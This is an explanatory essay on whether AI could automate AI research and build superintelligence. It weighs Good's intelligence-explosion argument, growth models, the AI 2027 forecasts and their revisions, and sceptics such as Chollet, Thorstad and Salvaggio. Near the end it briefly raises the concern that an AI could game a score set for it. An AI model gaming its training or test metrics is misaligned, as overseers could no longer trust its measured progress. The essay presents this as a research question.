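# Could AI Be Used to Build Superintelligence, and Why Do Forecasts Either Assume It or Leave It Out?

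## What it means for AI to build superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI more capable than large organisations of humans across a very broad range of tasks. No such system exists. One proposal is that AI would do much of the work of building one. Once AI systems can do the research that improves AI, the improved systems could do the next round of research, and so on, until they far exceed human ability. The idea dates from the 1960s, and leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research.

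The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work a capable human can do. Neither AGI nor artificial superintelligence (ASI) has an agreed threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, puts AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It sets a far higher bar for ASI, which would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The comparison limits the experts to 2010 technology because, with unlimited technology, they could build an ASI and use it to solve the problem. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does not qualify as an ASI because it excels in only one domain.

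AGI in DeepMind's sense would not necessarily be able to do AI research, because the median human is not an AI researcher. AI could also become able to do AI research before AGI exists, since a system could be excellent at improving AI while remaining poor at other work.

Recursive self-improvement means AI contributing to research that produces better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, as well as through a program rewriting its own code, as the name suggests. Writers also disagree about how much of the work the AI has to do. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) includes cases where humans still do almost everything and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, recursive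 self-improvement has already begun. The AI company Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found the usage so inconsistent that they built their models around a different concept, self-sustaining acceleration.

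### Assistance, automation and acceleration

The term is confusing because people often conflate three claims: that AI helps with AI research, that AI does all of it, and that progress then accelerates by itself.

Nobody seriously disputes that AI helps with AI research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic that show both this help and how far it can be from full automation. By May 2026, AI systems were writing over 80 per cent of the code the company approved. In August 2026, they completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

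Full automation would mean that AI does the whole job. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from what they call automatability, the point at which AI could make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might pass that point and still employ people because of regulation or because it is slow to change.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. Full automation does not guarantee it. If a company replaced a thousand researchers with a thousand AI systems that were equally good and cost the same, research would continue at the old pace. It would speed up only if the resulting better AI added more research ability than the next improvement required. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, if AI's contribution to research grew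 fast enough with each generation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, and the process amplifies itself when the number is above 1. The number can cross 1 at any level of intelligence, so we could not tell from an announcement of AGI whether it had.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work, and argued roughly as follows.

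1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design a better machine than any human can. Since humans designed it, that means a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same again, and so can each of its successors.
5. Therefore an "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

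**The move from step 4 to step 5 does not follow if improvements become harder to find.** Even if every machine designs a better one, without end, the total gain could be small. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument premise by premise and finds its most crucial assumption at this step. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers gives an example of how it might fail, in which a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising but never get more than about 21 per cent above where it began. If every generation instead gained 10 per cent, twenty-five generations would bring a more than tenfold increase.

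Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, if ideas become harder to find or some input becomes a bottleneck. Logic alone cannot settle which of Chalmers's two sequences AI research resembles, so it has to be measured.

Step 3 has a smaller gap. Good compares the machine with any one person, whereas organisations with thousands of researchers design today's AI. Copying the machine largely closes this gap. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, and if it costs about as much to run as today's AI, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Good also wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

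### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Good's loop is only one way to get to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues set out four.

Scaling means continuing the past decade's growth in computing power, model size and data. This might be enough to reach ASI even if no single system ever rose above human level, because enough computing power would run millions or billions of AGI copies at many times human speed. The paper says it is hard to argue that this would fall short of ASI. The main doubt it raises is whether the supply of money, energy and chips can keep growing for long enough.

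A new paradigm would be a design or training method sharply different from today's approach of training large neural networks on huge amounts of human-made data. It might, for example, learn from far less data or use far less energy. Genewein and colleagues think a new paradigm is nearly impossible to forecast.

Collectives of agents could become more capable than any of their members, as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. AI collectives would have some advantages over human ones. For example, an AGI chief executive could talk to virtually every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management. But human groups also benefit from the diversity of their members, and it is unclear how much diversity copies of one model can provide.

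The remaining route is recursive improvement, most obviously through better code and chip designs. Genewein and colleagues add two more mechanisms. AI output can become training material for the next generation, as when AlphaZero reached superhuman chess and Go by learning from its own play. Agents that specialise can also free up resources, which can then support more agents and further specialisation. Because there is no historical precedent on which to base a forecast, they allow for anything from explosive improvement to progress that soon stalls.

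Scaling, new paradigms and collectives do not require a feedback loop. Investors could pay for bigger data centres, and human scientists could discover the new paradigm, without AI contributing to AI research. So someone can reject Good's conclusion and still expect superintelligence, though probably later and at greater expense. In practice the routes would mix, since progress on one can speed up the others.

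### Effective compute

Scaling is the only one of the four routes with a record long enough to extrapolate. Progress is usually measured by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when less computing power is needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Genewein and colleagues derive the growth of effective compute from three trends.

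- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year.
- Spending on that hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade.
- Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. One measure is the cost of matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012.

These multiply to 11.25 times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. A newer estimate they also cite puts algorithmic gains at about sixfold a year, which would double the total to 22.5. The two estimates come from different methods, so the gap between them is not evidence that progress has sped up. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still give 4.5 times a year. Even at a more cautious 4 times a year, a job that costs a billion dollars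 in computing today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten.

Effective compute measures the inputs to AI, and ability does not necessarily grow at the same rate. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year produces only steady progress. The elevenfold figure also does not show that AI is improving itself. Much of that growth comes from investors' money, which is an outside input, and the factor is the same each year. If a software feedback loop were strong enough to accelerate, the algorithmic factor would itself keep rising, for example from 3 to 4 to 6, without a matching rise in researchers or computing power.

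### Three shapes of growth

A standard equation defines the difference between steady and accelerating growth precisely. If *A* is a measure of AI capability or efficiency, its rate of growth at any moment is *k* × *A*^*p*, where *k* is a constant and *p* is how strongly present ability contributes to further improvement. The table gives one example of each growth shape, with *k* chosen so that the first doubling always takes 12 months.

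| Shape of growth | *p* | Months taken by each of the first four doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Growth continues, but doublings take ever longer |
| Exponential | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Doublings keep the same pace |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Doublings crowd together, and *A* becomes infinite at 24 months |

All three curves are at the same height after one year, but at 23 months they are at about 3.2, 3.8 and 24 times the starting level. Forecasting is so hard here partly because the curves look much alike early on, when a measurement would be most useful.

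A 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes, includes the same halving as the hyperbolic row. Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and within four years speed passes every finite limit.

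Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes growth would literally reach infinity. At some point a limit takes hold and the curve bends into an S. The important claim is that a hyperbola might fit well for a while, over a very large range of capability. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date, a possibility that the standard equation obscures. Reaching infinity would require the time for each loop to shrink towards zero, and training a leading model can now take three months or more.

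The term "intelligence explosion" causes so much confusion because researchers use it for more than one of these shapes. Cunningham and colleagues use it in the strict sense, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it more loosely, as AI developing ever better AI while capabilities grow exponentially. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This last sense is the most useful for forecasting because it describes something that could happen in a finite world and that people could recognise if it did.

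### How forecasters treat the step

Some people take this step as their baseline. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Strictly, he is forecasting automation, and it would be a further claim that this automation would accelerate AI progress.

Others judge the step unlikely. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the intelligence explosion hypothesis, and Genewein and colleagues cite his work when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They also mention the view of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI may be a "normal technology", with effects that are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and that unfold slowly enough for societies to adapt.

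Most economic forecasters estimate how much AI will add to output but leave AI that improves AI out of their calculations. The final figure is the same as if they had given that step a probability of zero, even when they have never considered how likely it is.

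## The case for expecting AI to build superintelligence

People who expect AI to build superintelligence usually begin by arguing that AI research will be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. Chan and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper is the fullest statement of the case, point out that this research is mostly digital and that much of it has clear measures of success. A researcher who changes a training method can often see fairly soon whether the model scores higher or costs less to train. A company that automated this work would gain a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also have better data on their own research, and more expertise in it, than anyone else.

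METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If the recent trend holds, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that would take a skilled person several months. Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative. Good test results do not always carry over to real work, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

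### Millions of researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of researchers today. They reckon that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction.

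The estimate is generous because it assumes today's running costs and counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, although customers need some of it. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far too high, since one per cent of the central figure would still be 200,000 researchers.

Each extra researcher adds less than the last, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to happen in order. Chan and colleagues argue that numbers still matter, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but it is limited evidence that adding researchers would speed progress much, because losing nine-tenths of a small workforce could matter far more than multiplying a huge one by ten.

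### The software loop

The argument concentrates on software because companies can use a better algorithm in the next round of research almost at once, while a better chip takes years to manufacture and install. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore examines what would happen if a company's hardware never grew. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote it, also signed Chan's paper, so the two papers are not independent. They estimate that the efficiency of language models, both in training and in use, doubles about every six months. At that rate, a company could multiply its AI workforce a hundredfold in a little over three years without buying any chips, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

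A larger workforce should also find improvements faster, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues work through an example in which AI does all of a company's AI research.

1. Software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, which is about today's pace.
2. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, because the added research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.
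3. Nine doublings take about 17 months.
4. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth takes about five weeks.

This calculation ignores limits on computing power and data. It also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump from putting millions of AI researchers to work at once. The result depends almost entirely on the 76 per cent figure, which comes from limited historical data on how much harder AI research has become. If the figure were above 100 per cent, each doubling would take longer than the last and the acceleration would never start.

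Chan and colleagues accept that several things work against the loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and large training runs take time. They think the evidence on whether ideas are getting too hard to find favours acceleration. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on long training runs.

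### Who signed the paper, and what they signed

The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Four work for companies that develop AI: Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Jack Clark and the economist Anton Korinek at Anthropic. Korinek also holds a post at the University of Virginia. Most of the others work at universities or research institutes.

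Their firmest prediction is that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say only that "preliminary evidence suggests" an intelligence explosion could follow. They give no probability or date for one, and they say that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to set one off.

They also caution that AI might far surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally, and that even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technology much if it had to wait for experiments, materials and regulators. Hinton and Bengio signed a claim that the possibility of AI building superintelligence is serious enough for governments to prepare now, starting by requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. It would be wrong to cite either signature as a forecast that this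 will happen.

### How *AI 2027* calculates its dates

Other writers do give dates, and the best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 3 times by January 2027, 10 times by June and 50 times by September. At 3 times, the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

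The dates after March 2027 come from a separate calculation by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*. They define four milestones. For each, they estimate how many years human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI, and how much AI at that level would speed up the work. They hold the computing power for training fixed.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Years to the next milestone with humans only | Median date |
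|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder, but is much faster and cheaper | 5 | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

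The second row shows how the method works. Human researchers would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At a constant speed-up of 25, that would take nine months. But the speed-up rises from 25 towards 250 as the AI improves, so the simulation's median is about four months. In total, the forecast fits 118 years of human research into about 13 months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that research gets harder, so the time humans alone would need for each step grows from 4 years to 19 to 95. Progress accelerates in their forecast because the speed-up from AI grows even faster. They also allow for bottlenecks. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI workforce in March 2027 is equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Most of the extra labour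 is wasted because writing code is only one part of research and experiments still take time to run.

The weak point is the basis for the numbers, such as the 19 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes ten years' worth of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. Total research effort therefore has to grow by half, from 10 to 15. They define the next gap as twice as large, so effort has to grow by half and then by half again, from 15 to about 34, which takes another 19 years. If the five-year step took ten years instead, which is within their 80 per cent range of 1 to 25 years, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19.

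The speed-up of 25 has a similar problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied their guesses for individual factors, such as better choice of experiments, and got 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. Two other methods, based on small informal surveys of AI researchers, gave 26 and 24. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because both include the same 2.5-fold adjustment for making every researcher as good as the best, which comes from a survey of eight people.

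Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge wide uncertainty. Their 80 per cent range is June 2027 to after 2100 for the date of superintelligence, and 2.4 years to a million years for the last human-only gap. They later added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The calculation is most useful for showing that a fast takeoff requires speed-ups that grow faster than the difficulty of the research, and is much weaker evidence that one will happen.

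### Where March 2027 came from

The starting date came from another companion forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which extended METR's trend in task length. In early 2025 a leading AI model could do tasks that take a person about 15 minutes with 80 per cent reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic expected that length to double every 4.5 months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a person ten years.

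Going from 15-minute tasks to tasks that take ten years of work requires about 16 doublings, or six years at a steady pace. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, it takes about three years. Lifland put a 45 per cent chance on the trend speeding up in this way, before counting any help from AI in the research. Nikola Jurkovic thought that six-week tasks would be enough, which requires about ten doublings. So both the required task length and the shape of the trend were largely matters of judgement.

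After weighing other evidence, Lifland gave 2030 as the median date for a superhuman coder, and Jurkovic gave 2028. Both are later than the March 2027 date in *AI 2027*. The scenario uses 2027 because that was the single most likely year in its forecast, although a later date was more likely than not. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" outcome. Many newspapers missed this and later reported that Alexander and his co-authors had abandoned a confident prediction for 2027.

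### How the forecast has changed

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times, in both directions. The largest delay came in December 2025, when its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. Corrections to the model caused more of this change than new evidence did. The old version did not properly account for software research getting harder, and it left out the computing power that experiments need. A coding error had also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the early stages, which alone moved one estimate by about nine months.

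The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports how each author's forecast for AGI changed. It defines AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecast dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than the authors expected.

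By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast with AI, a gain equal to their unaided speed. He expected this gain to double every five months, and thought AI could replace human coders entirely once engineers were 20 times as fast, a gain of 19 times their unaided speed. Growing 19-fold takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as one reading of surveys of Anthropic's staff suggests, the date would be November 2027. Lifland and his coauthors suspect that the staff overestimate their own gains.

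In November 2026 the forecast returned almost to its original date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given one a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

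A forecast that moves this far in 19 months does not reliably predict the year. The latest revision also depends heavily on a single report about one company. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times around its central estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge what happens next.

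### How events compare with the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. The August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027, only a few months after the scenario's date.

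The scenario called early 2026 the period of "Coding Automation", which its authors consider very accurate. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI research into one national effort from mid-2026, but the authors had found no sign of this by August.

Lifland and colleagues now judge that the speed-up from AI itself is five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimates imply that AI makes overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. The scenario's figures cover only algorithms, so they are not directly comparable with this number. If algorithms supply half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, they would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. The scenario's figure for January 2027 is 3.

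Events have followed the scenario's early stages fairly closely, but those stages mostly extend existing trends. None of this tests the most important part of the forecast, the jump from a 5-fold speed-up to a 2,000-fold one, which is beyond anything anyone has observed.

### What the companies are aiming for

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to automate AI research. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026. According to The Gentle Light, a news digest, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named March 2028 as an internal goal for an automated AI researcher and has said that the company may miss it. Altman has also said that OpenAI is aiming for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word".

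A company can set goals like these without thinking it is likely to reach them. Anthropic has gone further and predicted AGI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, takes this to mean that AI could do all or virtually all AI research by then. The researcher expected events to clearly refute the prediction by mid-2027.

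Jack Clark puts the chance of AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, a more specific forecast than anything in the paper he signed with Chan. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a little under 30 per cent for a similar milestone, the full automation of AI research by the same date. That was almost twice its author's previous estimate.

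Clark's employer has a financial interest in the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing power, and the prospect of AI that improves itself helps to justify the cost. But their staff see new models before outsiders do, and their leaders don't always say what would help sales. Fortune reports that several prominent industry figures joined a call in September 2026 to slow AI development.

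Outside forecasters have less to gain financially, but they are not fully independent of the companies. The AI Futures Project counts company researchers' expectations as some evidence for its own dates. People who expect powerful AI soon may also be more likely to make a career of studying it. For this reason, Lifland used to discount forecasts from people in AI safety that predicted it would arrive soon.

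Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

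Mathematics is better evidence for the first prediction than for the second. A computer can check a proof, and an AI agent can similarly test whether a change to a training method worked. Chan and colleagues note that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and less reliable feedback from the real world.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that even a 20 per cent chance is high enough that the world needs a plan.

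## The case against expecting it

People have different reasons for doubting that AI will build superintelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Ege Erdil think AI could change the world enormously, but slowly. David Thorstad and the writer Eryk Salvaggio think nobody has shown that the explosion will happen. These differences matter when new evidence comes in, because an impressive AI result can undermine the claim that an explosion is impossible while providing little evidence about how fast AI will change the world.

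### Can intelligence grow in isolation?

Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, set out his argument in the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

Chollet begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign".

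But "every possible problem" includes worlds with no patterns. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would not help you predict the next toss. In the real world, you would conclude from those tosses that the coin is almost certainly biased. A simple rule that learns from past tosses will therefore do well with many different coins, and a person will do better still by also spotting repeating patterns such as heads, tails, tails. Some methods are more general than others in the world we live in, and the case for superintelligence requires only this.

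Chollet also argues that a brain is only one part of a larger system. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human intelligence, and people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world. Most of our ability to solve problems lies in books, tools and institutions. No individual person could build an AI more intelligent than themselves, so Chollet expects that no individual AI could either, and that doing so would take a civilisation.

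Yudkowsky replies that differences among humans are a poor guide to what is possible, since all human brains have much the same size and design. By Chollet's reasoning, humans couldn't reach the Moon because even the cleverest chimpanzees never built a rocket. A machine has also outdone a civilisation at one task. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and within three days it was far better than any human player. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this doesn't show that an AI could teach itself science this way. But it does refute the claim that no single system can surpass what a whole civilisation has learned.

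Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says it does not usually lead to an explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years.

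Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about the recent record of science, but blames human bureaucracy for it. He also points out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. This refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems tend to improve only linearly, although growth at a constant percentage rate is not an explosion either.

A thought experiment in the same reply is a stronger objection to the bottleneck argument. Suppose AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky guesses that AI might then progress 50 times faster instead of 1,000. Although the figure is a guess, the logic is sound. A bottleneck can cancel most of a speed-up and still leave an enormous one, so the existence of bottlenecks doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

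### The burden of proof

Thorstad makes a more careful argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He disputes the hypothesis's assumption that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, and he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

That claim is much stronger than it may appear. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes 20. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that such an unusual prediction needs unusually good evidence, and that rapid growth today does not provide it. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population growth and found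 that the population would become infinite in 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

He gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down in a similar way. Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s, it led to less than one. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instant and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the job gets only ten times faster. Physical limits matter too, since the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

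Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings proportionately more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding.

The evidence on the other side was thin when Thorstad wrote. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation, from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. The comparison also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries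 may well have been more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design computers.

There are good replies to much of this, one being that most current forecasts require far less growth than the hypothesis Thorstad argues against. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. If a company made three years of progress in six months and then stalled, that would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense Chan and colleagues use, and it could be dangerous.

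Another reply concerns Thorstad's own example of computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, but chips kept improving at the same pace because the industry put much more labour and money into research. Thorstad points out this cannot go on for ever. People who expect an explosion answer that AI itself would supply the extra researchers, so it is not enough to show that ideas are getting harder to find.

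The chess ratings are also less discouraging than they look. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the scale. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's task length is now an obvious candidate, and its doubling time has shortened. But companies were also spending far more on computing power over those years, so the trend cannot show that AI is accelerating itself.

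Thorstad's argument works well against anyone who treats an intelligence explosion as close to certain, as Good did. But he goes too far when he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Weak evidence for an extraordinary claim is a reason to give it a low probability, but how low depends on measurements his paper mostly does not attempt.

### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

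Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. An improvement loop needs a signal that shows which changes are improvements, and something that can change the signal when it stops being useful. If people provide the signal and revise it, the AI is not improving itself in any very strong sense.

Companies now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the kind of text that leads to correct answers. Salvaggio accepts that this method has made models better at mathematics and coding. But he denies that a model that improves at checkable tasks must also be improving at everything else research requires.

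His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers took questions from unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. AI agents had to design a study to answer each question, run it and evaluate the results. The scientists then graded the work. The agents could build the infrastructure for an experiment, but they made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had obviously failed.

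This result is a serious problem for anyone who thinks AI can already do research alone, because knowing when to give up is a large part of the job. It is weaker evidence about the models of 2028. Salvaggio warns believers against dismissing the result as a fault of existing models, but one experiment cannot show whether the fault is permanent.

Salvaggio also worries that a closed loop will degrade. Today's AI agents are often copies of one model with the same training, and he compares a system that takes in its own output to a microphone picking up the sound of its own speaker. A closed loop can degrade this way, but it doesn't have to. AlphaZero played only against itself and kept improving, because the rules of the game determined who had won and so gave it reliable feedback without outside data.

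AI research may have plenty of reliable feedback as well. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, lists some of the things a company could measure:

- how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open problems in mathematics it can solve
- how fast it could work out general relativity if it had read nothing written after 1700.

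He adds that advances on narrow tests often turn out to be useful much more widely. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation.

Patel also quotes a sharper version of the objection from Cindy Wu. Before an AI can aim for a higher score, somebody has to define a score that the AI cannot game and create the data and tests for it. Wu thinks this is most of the work of building AGI.

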